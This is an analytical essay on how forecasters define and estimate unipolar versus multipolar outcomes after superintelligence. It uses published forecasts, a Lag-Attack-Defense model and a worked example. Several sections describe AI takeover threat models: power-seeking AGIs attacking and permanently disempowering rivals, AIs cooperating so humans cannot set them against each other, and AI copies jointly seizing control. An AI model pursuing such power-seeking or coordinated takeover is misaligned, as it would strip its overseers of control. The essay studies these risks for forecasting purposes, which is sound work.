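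Each of a billion colonies would have its own watchman, the strongest power in that system. The watchmen could not all confer, because a message takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. They would still count as one pole on the subjects in the code, since they would all give the same rulings. On everything else the colonies would be separate societies, so the outcome could accurately be called unipolar on the subjects in the code and multipolar on the rest.

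The watchmen would agree less whenever the code changed. If the colonists voted to forbid something new, the update would spread no faster than light, so for tens of thousands of years an act could be forbidden at one star and allowed at another.

Identical watchmen would also share any flaw. Forethought suggests using different designs to enforce the same code, but admits that this has a drawback. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. With a single design, there is a 1% chance that every colony's watchman endangers it. With a hundred independent designs, a flaw would affect only about one colony in a hundred, but the chance that at least one design is flawed rises to 63%. If a single unsupervised colony can destroy the rest, a hundred designs are much more dangerous than one.

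The code might be very hard to change, so Forethought wants people to settle it only after long reflection. Forethought would probably oppose the whole plan without strong guarantees that the watchmen would enforce only the code. The watchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe has carried galaxies too far apart ever to affect one another again, because a disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread. That would replace one pole with a great many. Without watchmen, though, colonies could create as much suffering as they liked within their own borders.

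### When nobody is in control

An ASI could keep the peace without anyone controlling the economy. Another reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* noted that people could still gradually lose their influence under a watchman, although countries might feel less pressure to compete if nobody could invade them. In such a world, the watchman would control war, but perhaps nobody would control the world's general direction.

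In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how this could happen without any AI trying to seize power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. In the United States, wages and salaries make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A custom or ideology that ruins the people who follow it tends to disappear with them.

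AI could remove this dependence in small steps, each sensible for whoever takes it. A company replaces its managers with AI because its competitors have done so. A government does the same with its officials and soldiers. Those who refuse lose business or influence to those who don't. When a government gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies, it has less reason to listen to voters, much as governments funded by oil can often ignore their citizens.

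Attempts to solve the problem in one place can make it worse in another. If people lose their jobs, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and that getting each AI to do what its owner wants would not be enough.

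They distinguish two degrees of the problem. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to get food, energy or land because AI-run businesses can outbid them. Counting controllers could give zero in either case, so the count would not show whether people were comfortable or starving.

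In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, but no single person, organisation or machine is the cause. The stories develop an idea he and Krueger had described a year earlier, of companies that run without people and supply one another. They illustrate what Critch calls a *robust agent-agnostic process*, which does not depend much on which agents carry out which parts of it. He gives wars and economies as examples. If one automated steel company closed or decided to hold back, another would take its customers and the process would continue.

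Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, says that roles explain such a process better than particular agents do. Knowing whether a market has monopolies, unions and working regulators is more useful than knowing what a particular company will do.

"Multipolar" describes the causes of these disasters reasonably well, because many competitors take part and each might hold back if it could be sure the others would too. Critch uses the word this way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI disasters, similarly lists the "polarity" of a gradual loss of control as "multi-agent" because no single agent causes it.

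"Multipolar" is a poor description of a world of automated companies that are all forced to compete. In a multipolar outcome several actors hold power, so there is someone to deter, bribe or negotiate with. Here, a treaty between the five largest companies would achieve little if a sixth could take over their business, and nobody could sign on behalf of the whole market. The number of companies may also make no difference. If mergers reduced a thousand companies to ten, each still forced to compete in the same way, people would have no more say than before. Calling this world "multipolar" would group it with a stable peace among five governments, which has almost nothing in common with it.

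Some people doubt that the process would get so far if the AIs were loyal to their owners. A company could replace all its workers, trade with other automated companies, match their efficiency, and still spend its profits on whatever its shareholders wanted, so everyone who owned shares would keep some control. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise. They also cite Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the country's wealth when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. However, those entrepreneurs were human, and many aristocrats remained rich.

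*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. If millions of people lost their jobs, they might well elect a government that banned the technology, or stop buying the products that paid for it. This objection is strongest at the beginning, when governments still need their citizens, and would weaken once AI companies had other AI companies as customers and governments had AI police.

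A forecaster can test whether anyone is still in control by asking what would happen if every government agreed to stop the automated companies. If the companies would close, the governments still hold power collectively but aren't using it, so the outcome can fairly be called "multipolar". If the companies would carry on, and none of them could change the overall direction, nobody is in control.

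## Published forecasts and what each one counts

Forecasters seldom state what they count as a unipolar or multipolar outcome. Readers can usually infer it from the wording, along with the conditions the forecaster assumes and the date by which the outcome must occur. Some forecasters give a probability, while others say only that an outcome is likely.

### One agency, eventually

Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that "Earth-originating intelligent life will (eventually) form a singleton". In 2005 he judged it "more likely true than not", which could mean any probability above 50%. The forecast counts decision-making agencies at the highest level, whatever they consist of.

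Superintelligence is only one of the routes to a singleton that Bostrom considers. People have organised into larger and larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and regional alliances, and he notes that this trend leads to a singleton if it continues. Surveillance, reliable lie detection and better communication could help a singleton form. Cryptography could make that harder, at least for a singleton that relies on strong central control. A war fought with weapons of mass destruction might speed the process, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. Someone who expects no superintelligence could therefore accept his forecast. People who expect military unipolarity are predicting something narrower, a worldwide monopoly on violence.

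Bostrom sets no deadline. *Paths to singleton*, a framework for thinking about how a singleton might arise, treats the change from many powers to a singleton as one-way, because a singleton would have the motive and the means to stop any rival from appearing. If that is right, the chance that a singleton has formed can only grow as the deadline gets later, and a forecaster could consistently say 20% by 2050, 45% by 2100 and 70% eventually. Bostrom, however, says only that a singleton *might* be permanently stable. If singletons can fall, "a singleton will have formed by 2100" and "there will be a singleton in 2100" are different forecasts.

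A forecast of many AIs can also allow for a singleton later on. Millidge's *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* counts a future as polytheistic if AIs of roughly equal power reach a fairly stable balance, or at least coexist for a long period. If they coexisted for 500 years before one took over, Millidge's polytheism and Bostrom's singleton hypothesis would both have come true. Millidge observes that most discussion of AI, at least until recently, assumed that a single AI would end up in control. We can't infer a probability from that, because writers may have assumed one AI simply because one is easier to think about.

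### A market on a single superintelligence

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions about the future, and the price of a "yes" serves as a probability. In April 2025, the question *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* was priced at 64%.

The title continues "that it will become a singleton", but the full text below it only requires the superintelligence to become "more powerful than any single government (i.e., unipolar AI takeoff)", which would not necessarily make it a singleton. The United States in 2000 was more powerful than any other government, but it was not a singleton. A superintelligence that could defeat the United States or China alone, but not both together, would satisfy the full text but not the title.

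The question comes from a list of predictions by the researcher Jacy Anthis, and whoever settles the bets has to take Anthis's clarifications into account. In the comments, Anthis reduces the question to the order of three events:

1. Somebody creates the first superintelligence.
2. That superintelligence becomes more powerful than any single government.
3. Somebody creates a second superintelligence.

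The answer is yes if the second event happens before the third. Anthis adds that a race between several superintelligences can only begin after the third event, so such a race does not affect the answer.

This leads to some odd answers. Suppose one company creates a superintelligence in March and a rival creates another in April. The older AI overtakes every government in May, disables the younger one in June, and rules the world from then on. The market's answer is no, even though a singleton has formed. Now suppose instead that the older AI overtakes every government before the end of March, the younger one arrives in April, and the two share the world for a thousand years. The answer is yes, although there was never a singleton. The answer depends on whether the first superintelligence overtakes every government before anyone builds a second. If the leading companies are still only a few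 months apart when the first is built, it may have only a few months to do this, unless it can hold the others back.

The price also depends on what counts as a second superintelligence. If every running copy counted, the third event would follow the first within minutes, and the answer would almost certainly be no. A price of 64% makes sense only if traders treat identical copies as one. Traders have less guidance on whether a fine-tuned version counts as a second.

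One commenter thought that several superintelligences with different strengths might appear before any AI could do everything. Anthis replied that a machine vastly better than people in a single domain would not count as a superintelligence, because superintelligence is a kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. A superintelligence that obeys a government is harder to classify. If the first one takes orders from the American president, it adds to the American government's power, and it is not obvious that it could ever be more powerful than that government.

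The 64% is weak evidence. Only 18 people had traded, and they may have to wait a very long time for a result because the question stays open until 2300.

### Fewer than 25 people

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, an article in Forethought's newsletter by the LessWrong user nonplus (2026), counts people instead of machines. It puts the chance that "fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future" at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that the alignment problem is solved, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

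Heads of government account for most of the 23%. In the two likeliest scenarios, an autocracy pulls ahead of its democratic rivals in AI, or a democracy's elected leader joins forces with one of the top AI companies. Routes that involve the leader of an AI company alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's government could notice the threat and would be strong enough to stop it. On whether a company could overpower nations, nonplus is thus closer to Linch, who expected governments to nationalise the companies, than to Cotra.

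The 25-person threshold does not determine the number of poles. Twenty-four people split between two hostile juntas would fall under the threshold but form two poles. A committee of 30 that always acted together would be one pole but too large for the estimate to include. A president and a chief executive who took power together would fall well under the threshold whether they stayed partners or became rivals.

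The remaining 77% includes worlds with many independent states, but also worlds with a democratic world government, which would be a singleton, so it is not the probability of a multipolar outcome. Someone could consistently accept both this estimate and Bostrom's.

The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment. If a reader gives a 40% chance that both happen, the chance that both happen and fewer than 25 people end up in control is 0.4 × 0.23, or about 9%. To get an overall probability, the reader would have to add the chance that a small group takes control in other futures. The estimate also leaves out every future in which a misaligned AI takes over, which is what many people mean by "unipolar". According to nonplus, the ranges around the figures are wide, and the figures mix gut estimates with a simple model that takes more detailed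 gut estimates as its inputs.

*By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* makes a more pessimistic forecast, without giving a number. It argues that whoever builds the first artificial superintelligence, the result will "by strong default" be "a de facto global dictatorship". Liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no individual can do too much damage, and the essay argues that even an aligned superintelligence would end that balance, because whoever controlled it could defeat any opposition. In its example, DARPA, the American military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence, the head of the training programme decides to seize power, and nobody can do much about it.

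The essay and the 23% estimate disagree about the world, not just about what to count, since both count people in control and both cover futures in which AI does what its controllers want. A dictator and a few close associates would normally number fewer than 25, so anyone who accepts the "strong default" should put the probability far above 23%. The two writers differ over whether anyone could stop a small group in time. A government that notices a dangerous company early might be able to, but stopping a plotter who already ran the government's own project would be much harder.

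### A disagreement that turned out to be about definitions

In a 2021 online forum discussion, a forecaster and a questioner found that they had been counting different things. The forecaster thought unipolar outcomes were more likely than multipolar ones, and the questioner doubted it.

The questioner and the forecaster had been discussing whether humans could keep control by playing AIs off against one another, and the British conquest of India came up as a comparison. The questioner pointed out that the people of India started at a disadvantage, while humans currently have the advantage over AIs, but conceded that sides that looked weaker had sometimes gained strength quickly and won. The forecaster answered that the British had looked like the weaker side at first.

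The questioner then asked why a fast takeoff, a rapid climb in AI ability from roughly human level to far beyond it, should produce only one AI. The questioner thought developers would probably create several AGIs of comparable ability at about the same time, perhaps all within one laboratory. They might train several versions with random differences to see how the results varied. If training were very expensive, they might make only one, but they would still run many instances of it. The questioner allowed that the situation might still be effectively unipolar if all these AIs had roughly the same values.

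In reply, the forecaster separated two claims. The main one was that AIs would probably cooperate well enough with one another that humans could not retain control by setting them against each other. The stronger claim, which the forecaster held with less confidence, was that a unipolar takeoff was likely. The forecaster gave a probability of more than 50% but less than 90% that at least one of two things would be true:

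- One AI, or one "copy-clan" of AIs, would be far enough ahead of the others during the period that mattered.
- The AIs that mattered would have such similar values and worldviews that a serious failure to cooperate was out of the question.

The second possibility makes this definition of "unipolar" very broad. Even if ten companies each had their own superintelligence, the forecaster would count one pole as long as the AIs were sufficiently like-minded.

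The questioner wasn't sure that the AIs would cooperate so easily. Humans could forbid them to coordinate, and some AIs might inform on the rest, as people do when others plot against a dictator. But dictatorships tend to fall eventually, and the questioner agreed that such measures alone probably wouldn't keep humans in control for very long.

The questioner also used a different definition, under which an outcome was multipolar if it contained agents whose values differed more than trivially, unless those agents merged into a single compromise agent. Small differences in training data or in the random numbers used in training might be enough to make values differ this much. Humans are almost clones and learn their values in similar ways, yet they disagree about a great deal.

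The forecaster replied that people care about polarity because they worry about conflict, so it made sense to define polarity by whether conflict was a significant possibility. The forecaster agreed that a multipolar takeoff was more likely than not under the questioner's definition.

The same person gave a probability above 50% to a unipolar outcome and another above 50% to a multipolar one. The two forecasts are consistent because some futures are unipolar under one definition and multipolar under the other. If the probabilities were 60% and 70%, for example, futures that count as both would have a probability of at least 30%. In those futures, AIs with different values coexist and have no serious prospect of fighting.

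Neither definition settles every case. The forecaster's definition would count Norway and Sweden as one pole, since nobody expects them to go to war. The questioner's definition requires deciding what counts as an agent. The United States can count as one agent or as 330 million, and even one person has conflicting emotions. The questioner noted that people are more inclined to see many agents where conflict is a real possibility, which leads back to the forecaster's definition.

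### A race between attack and defence

Neither participant in that exchange calculated a probability. In *The polarity problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein try to show how to calculate the probability that only one superintelligence survives, given that at least one AGI exists that plans strategically and seeks power. They think several superintelligences would probably be safer for humanity, but their calculation doesn't depend on that.

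Their Lag-Attack-Defense model imagines two AGIs, one of which starts earlier. The leader wants to remove any rival that could interfere with its plans, so it prepares an attack. The second AGI expects this and prepares a defence. Four lengths of time describe the race:

- Lag time is how long after the leader the second AGI begins its takeoff.
- Takeoff time, as they define it, runs from an AGI's creation until it is pursuing its goals on its own and has become able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
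- Attack time is how long the leader then needs to plan and carry out its attack.
- Defence time is how long the second AGI needs, after its own takeoff, to plan and put up its defence.

A successful attack disempowers the rival permanently. If the second AGI has finished its defence first, the attack fails, however strong the attacker is.

Measured from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes after takeoff time + attack time. The defence is ready after lag time + takeoff time + defence time. The outcome is unipolar if the attack comes first:

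takeoff time + attack time < lag time + takeoff time + defence time

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels out:

attack time < lag time + defence time

Suppose takeoff lasts 100 days, the second AGI is 10 days behind the leader, an attack takes 20 days to prepare and a defence takes 5. The leader can attack on day 120, but the second AGI has its defence ready on day 115, so both survive. If takeoff lasted 1,000 days, the defence would be ready on day 1,015 and the attack would come on day 1,020, so both would still survive. A 20-day lag would change the outcome of the 100-day takeoff, because the defence would not be ready until day 125.

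In Bostrom's example of two projects six months apart, the leader's advantage grew because progress accelerated towards the end of the takeoff. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, however, the shape of the takeoff doesn't change the value of a six-month lead, because an AGI's strength has no effect on whether its attack succeeds. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the shape could matter if a stronger attacker had a better chance of winning. Takeoff also matters if its length differs between the two AGIs. In the example with a 20-day lag, a second AGI whose takeoff was 10 days shorter than the leader's would have its defence ready on day 115 and survive.

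### Where the 92% comes from

Nobody knows how long these periods will be, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways to calculate a probability despite the uncertainty. One requires only guesses about which period will be longest. If the lag is longer than the attack time, the leader strikes before the second AGI has completed its takeoff. If the defence takes longer than the attack, the leader wins however short the lag is.

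As an illustration, they suppose that someone is confident that the lag will last months, that attacks and defences will take days, and that a defence will take about half as long as an attack. That person might give these probabilities to the six possible orders:

| Longest | Middle | Shortest | Probability | AGIs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | Attack | Defence | 0.70 | One |
| Lag | Defence | Attack | 0.20 | One |
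| Defence | Attack | Lag | 0.01 | One |
| Defence | Lag | Attack | 0.01 | One |
| Attack | Lag | Defence | 0.04 | One or two |
| Attack | Defence | Lag | 0.04 | One or two |

The first four rows add up to 0.92, which is a lower bound for unipolar outcomes because some of the remaining 0.08 may be unipolar as well. If the attack takes 10 days, the lag is 6 days and the defence takes 5, the leader wins by a day, because the lag and defence together take 11 days. If the lag is instead 3 days and the defence takes 2, both AGIs survive.

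The 0.92 is calculated from supposed inputs, so it isn't a prediction that superintelligence will be unipolar. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a provisional case, based partly on cybersecurity, that attacks will often take less time than either the defence or the lag. If a system has 100 security flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, the chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found is only 1%. If the defender finds and fixes 90 of the 100, the chance rises to 90%. Attackers therefore have the advantage when both sides invest little, but this may reverse when both invest a lot. The lag should be shorter if many projects are close together, and longer if progress comes in unpredictable jumps.

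The other method needs an average for each length of time and a standard deviation, which measures how far the actual value is likely to stray from that average. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that each length of time follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and work through two examples. If the numbers are in days, they are:

| | Lag time | Attack time | Defence time | Chance of one AGI |
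|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 (standard deviation 3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | Almost 100% |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | About 0.3% |

In the first example, the attack comes an average of 60 + 3 − 6 = 57 days before the defence. If the three times vary independently, the standard deviation of this margin is the square root of 3² + 1² + 1², or about 3.3 days. The average margin is 17 times that, so the leader practically always wins. In the second example, the average margin is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 days, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 days. The leader wins only if the margin is at least 12 days above average, which happens about 0.3% of the time.

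These results are extremely sensitive to the inputs. If the average lag in the second example were 27 days instead of 15, the average margin would be zero and the chance of a single AGI would be 50%. If the average lag were 39 days, that chance would be about 99.7%. A 24-day change in one average therefore turns a nearly certain multipolar outcome into a nearly certain unipolar one, and nobody can predict the lag between two superintelligences that precisely. Inputs that reflected this uncertainty would have much larger standard deviations, and the results would be less extreme.

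### If the AIs can choose

In the simple model, there are two AGIs, each knows its position, the leader only attacks and the other only defends, and both act automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then relax these four assumptions.

An AGI that can choose will compare what it might gain and lose. Let p be its estimate of the chance that an attack would succeed, W the value of winning, F the value of a failed attack and N the value of not attacking. It attacks if

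p × W + (1 − p) × F > N

which is the same as

p > (N − F) / (W − F)

Suppose the leader values winning at 100, not attacking at 60 and a failed attack at 0. Attacking is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60%. If a failed attack is worth 55, because the rival can do little in return, a chance above about 11% is enough. Attacking therefore becomes less attractive when sanctions or retaliation make failure worse, or when profitable trade makes peace better. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect leaders almost always to attack unless there is a substantial penalty for failure. They expect the other side almost always to defend, because the consequences of being caught without a defence are permanent.

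Letting either AGI attack changes little. The second AGI starts later, so if the leader is building a defence, the second AGI's attack can succeed only if the lag plus the attack time is less than the leader's defence time. With a lag of 10 days and an attack time of 20 days, the leader's defence would have to take more than 30 days. The second AGI also risks being attacked while it prepares.

Uncertainty about who is ahead has a greater effect. An AGI that doesn't know its position has less reason to expect its attack to succeed and more reason to fear someone else's, so it is more likely to defend. Having more rivals also favours defence, because an AGI has to beat them all to be the only one left. Even a 90% chance against each of five rivals gives only a 59% chance of beating all five, if the contests are independent. The simple model favours a single survivor when attacks are quick,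 but adding uncertainty and more rivals makes several survivors more likely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't combine all this into an overall probability.

They discuss further changes but don't model them. Takeoff, attack and defence times could differ between AGIs, and an attack could have a chance of succeeding instead of a certain result. AGIs might learn their rivals' decisions before making their own, and might meet more than once, so one that survived the first attack could lose a later one. A multipolar result in the model therefore doesn't rule out the singleton that Bostrom expects eventually.

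### Copies and agreements

The model also needs a rule for what counts as one AGI. Suppose a company releases a million copies of the same AGI at once. If each counts separately, the lag between them is zero, and any copy that can attack faster than the others can defend could try to wipe them out. But an AGI in the model attacks because its rivals might interfere with its plans, and copies that all want the same outcome have much less reason to attack one another. If none attacks, a million AGIs survive, and the outcome is multipolar if we count instances but unipolar if we count lineages.

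A forecaster could instead treat the million copies as one attacker and measure the lag to the next lineage. That seems more sensible if the copies share an aim, but the model doesn't specify how to count them. Two fine-tunes of one base model are even harder to count, because whether they would attack each other depends on how far fine-tuning has changed their goals, and none of the four lengths of time measures that.

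Agreements cause a similar problem. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AGIs won't avoid conflict by bargaining. They draw on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that fighting can be rational when each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or when neither can trust the other to keep a deal. They think both conditions apply here. If the second AGI gave up resources in return for peace, the leader could take them and still gain by attacking afterwards. The concessions would also strengthen the leader, which might make an attack more tempting.

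AIs may be able to solve this problem by merging into one, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027* without either attacking the other. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, two AGIs can become one only through a successful attack, so the model treats two AGIs that merge the same way as two that leave each other alone. It can estimate the chance that one AGI destroys the other, but estimating the chance of a single pole also requires estimating how likely they are to merge.

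### Why the numbers can't be averaged

The market's 64% and the 23% from nonplus can't be meaningfully averaged, because the market covers the order in which three events happen, while the 23% covers the size of the group in control, and only in futures where alignment is solved. The Lag-Attack-Defense model assumes an AGI that seeks power and acts on its own, so it mostly describes futures that the 23% leaves out. The numbers here could all be correct at once, except for the "strong default" and the two worked distributions, which are alternative sets of assumptions.

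| Forecast | What it counts | Conditions | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Agencies at the highest level | None about AI | Eventually | Above 50% for one |
| The Manifold question | Superintelligences that exist when the first overtakes every government | None stated | Open until 2300 | 64% for one, in April 2025 |
| nonplus | People in control | Superintelligence this century, alignment solved | No date for the takeover | About 23% for fewer than 25 |
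| *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* | People in control | Someone builds superintelligence | No date | No number; dictatorship "by strong default" |
| The 2021 forecaster's definition | AIs or groups of AIs that might seriously fight | An AI takeoff | During the takeoff | Between 50% and 90% for one |
| The 2021 questioner's definition, same forecaster | AIs with different values | An AI takeoff | During the takeoff | Above 50% for more than one |
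| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, six orders | AGIs that survive | A power-seeking AGI, a lag of months, attacks within days | After the first attack or defence | At least 92% for one |
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, long lag | AGIs that survive | A power-seeking AGI; average lag 60, attack 6, defence 3 | After the first attack or defence | Almost 100% for one |
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, short lag | AGIs that survive | A power-seeking AGI; average lag 15, attack 30, defence 3 | After the first attack or defence | About 0.3% for one |

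## One set of beliefs, several forecasts: a worked example

Published forecasters disagree about the future as well as about what counts as unipolar or multipolar, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between their forecasts comes from definitions. An invented example with two forecasters can isolate the effect of definitions. Their probabilities are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates of what will happen.

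Ines and Omar both expect superintelligence to lead to one of six worlds. They agree about what each world would be like but not about how likely it is.

| World | What it is like | Ines | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | One state runs the only superintelligent lineage and has a monopoly on force | 15% | 35% |
| Rivals | Two equally strong states each have their own lineage, and they have no agreement | 20% | 15% |
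| Treaty | The same two states have a treaty that they enforce together and neither can leave | 20% | 5% |
| Shared model | Many equally strong governments run copies of one lineage, and the copies obey them | 15% | 5% |
| Blocked leader | One state has the only superintelligent model, but its rivals' nuclear weapons keep it from controlling them | 15% | 5% |
| Many powers | Many equally strong governments and companies have their own lineages and no agreement | 15% | 35% |

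Any country that the table leaves out is too weak to resist the ones in it.

Treaty and Blocked leader both have a basis in the literature. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention that AGI might let countries make binding commitments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which leaves rivals at one state's mercy, from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries in many ways but nuclear deterrence still works. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect that in the second case the winner of a race to AGI would prevail in proxy wars but not rule the world.

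### Five meanings of "unipolar"

To find the probability of a unipolar outcome, Ines and Omar each add up the worlds that qualify.

| What counts as unipolar | Worlds that qualify | Ines | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One actor controls the world, with allies counted separately | Monopoly | 15% | 35% |
| One actor has by far the most capability | Monopoly, Blocked leader | 30% | 40% |
| One agency makes the decisions, and a coalition acting as one counts as one agency | Monopoly, Treaty | 35% | 40% |
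| The most capable AIs all belong to one lineage | Monopoly, Shared model, Blocked leader | 45% | 45% |
| Any of these | Monopoly, Treaty, Shared model, Blocked leader | 65% | 50% |

Ines can therefore say 15% or 65% without changing her beliefs. Omar thinks a unipolar outcome is much likelier than she does under the strictest definition, but less likely than she does under the loosest. In a public debate on whether the future will be unipolar, the side each of them argued would depend on the definition.

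The strictest rule requires control of the world, not just of the most powerful AI. In Blocked leader, one state commands the only superintelligence but doesn't control the world, so this rule excludes it. If Ines counted control of the most powerful AI as enough, she would have to include Blocked leader, and her forecast would rise from 15% to 30%.

The choice of definition changes Omar's forecast less than Ines's because he puts most of his probability on worlds that every rule classifies the same way. Monopoly is unipolar under every rule, and Rivals and Many powers are unipolar under none. Only the classification of the other three worlds depends on the rule. Ines gives those three a total of 50%, so her lowest and highest answers are 50 percentage points apart. Omar gives them 15%, so his answers range only from 35% to 50%.

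Their agreement about lineages is a coincidence. Ines gets 45% from three worlds at 15% each, while Omar gets 35 of his 45 points from Monopoly alone. To match Omar's beliefs, Ines would have to move 40 percentage points of probability from some worlds to others. A survey that asked only about lineages would record them as having the same opinion. If nobody defined "unipolar", they might also both answer 35% because Ines included coalitions and Omar didn't.

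Real forecasts can vary in this way too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 59 people gave a 33% chance of "yes" on *Will transformative AI result in a singleton?* (2023), and 32 people gave a 7% chance of "yes" on *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* Both forecasts could be right, because a government, a coalition or an AI could form a singleton without any company dominating the economy.

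### If the AIs rebel

In Shared model, every copy obeys its government. Suppose Ines decides there is instead a 40% chance that the copies will seize control together. That moves 0.4 × 15 = 6 points from Shared model to a new world where one AI lineage controls everything. If the copies keep acting as a single AI, Ines's answer under the strictest rule rises from 15% to 21%, and Omar's, with the same 40%, rises from 35% to 37%.

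Ines's answers for capability and for a single agency also rise by 6 points, to 36% and 41%. Her answer for lineages stays at 45%, because the rebellion changes who is in control but not which AIs exist. In this world, a forecaster therefore has to consider alignment when counting controllers but not when counting lineages.

There is some evidence that copies might fail together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single hostile prompt or unfamiliar situation could make every agent built on one base model fail at once. But a joint takeover would be much harder than a simultaneous failure, because the copies would also have to want compatible things and find a way to coordinate. If they took over and then came into conflict with each other, the result would look more like Many powers than Monopoly.

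Different lineages might rebel together too. Capable models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes, and *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found the same pattern among AI agents in financial markets. The two states' AIs might also cooperate against both governments, as Cotra warns.

Ines might also put a 10% chance on a joint rebellion in Rivals, which amounts to 2 percentage points. If the two AIs then merge, her strictest answer rises again, from 21% to 23%. If they remain allies with separate forces, it stays at 21%, because the strictest rule counts allies separately.

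In Monopoly, a rebellion would not change the count. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state with a decisive lead could replace international anarchy with a hierarchy, but that a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch". Ines's original 15% covers both possibilities, so whether humans will be in charge is a separate question.

### If the nuclear weapons stop working

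Blocked leader could also turn into Monopoly. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that deterrence has survived mainly because disarming a nuclear power would cost too much. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, one side can easily build more missiles than the other can afford to intercept. AI might cut the cost of designing and making military hardware by a factor of ten or more. If the leader's interceptors fell to $100,000 while the other side's missiles still cost $1 million, the advantage would reverse. The leader might also be able to afford enough radar satellites and underwater drones to track every submarine.

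Goldstein and Salib are less sure that this would work. Nuclear weapons are old, simple machines that nobody can hack over a network, and seawater limits how far useful information about a submarine can travel. A threatened state could also build a "dead hand", a system that launches its missiles automatically if nobody is left to stop it. That might preserve deterrence, but it would make accidental nuclear war more likely.

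This disagreement affects Ines's forecast. On the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024), 34 forecasters gave a probability of 30%. If Ines used that figure, 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points would move from Blocked leader to Monopoly. With the 6 points from Shared model, her strictest answer would be 25.5%. The 30% may be too low for her forecast, because the title doesn't limit the question to cases where only one state has the AI, and deterrence seems more likely to fail when one side is far ahead.

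### What a forecast question has to settle

Ines and Omar could avoid most of this confusion by agreeing on a precise question. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether the event happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know what "decline" means, and "Will the outcome be unipolar?" fails for the same reason.

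Even simple words can make a forecasting question ambiguous. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling a cultured-meat dish for less than $100. By the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as "regularly" selling something, and an arbiter had to decide. The AI researcher Jacob Pfau guesses that a third of the AI questions on Metaculus, and two-thirds of those on Manifold, are ambiguous enough to shift a careful forecaster's answer by more than 10%.

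The Metaculus singleton question is a good one to rewrite. According to the criteria Pfau quotes, the answer is yes if the most powerful AI system accounts for more than half of world economic output within five years of the first transformative AI, meaning one that raises economic growth to 20–30% a year.

These criteria don't match the title very well. In Blocked leader, the leading state's AI might produce 60% of the world's output, which would make the answer yes even though the state couldn't control its rivals. In Monopoly, the ruling state's AI might produce only 40%, and the answer would be no. In Shared model, the answer would depend on whether copies run by a hundred governments count as one "system".

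A better version of the question would be "Ten years after world output first grows by at least 20% in one year, will a single agency have had a worldwide monopoly on force for the previous five years?" The resolution criteria need to specify six things.

| | What to decide | In the rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Who or what can be a pole | A person, organisation, state or AI. Copies of an AI belong to whoever can order them to stop. Copies that nobody can stop are one AI if they carry out joint decisions |
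| Coalition rule | When several actors count as one | They enforce joint decisions on one another, and no member keeps forces that would let it leave |
| Control test | What shows that the pole is in control | It commands or has disabled every nuclear weapon and every superintelligent AI, and no war between states has lasted more than 30 days |
| Scope | Which decisions and places matter | War and superintelligent AI, on Earth and in any space settlement able to attack it. Taxes, schools and other laws don't matter |
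| Date | When to check | Ten years after the first year of 20% growth. The question is cancelled if there has been no such year by 2060 |
| Duration | How long control must last | The whole of the previous five years |

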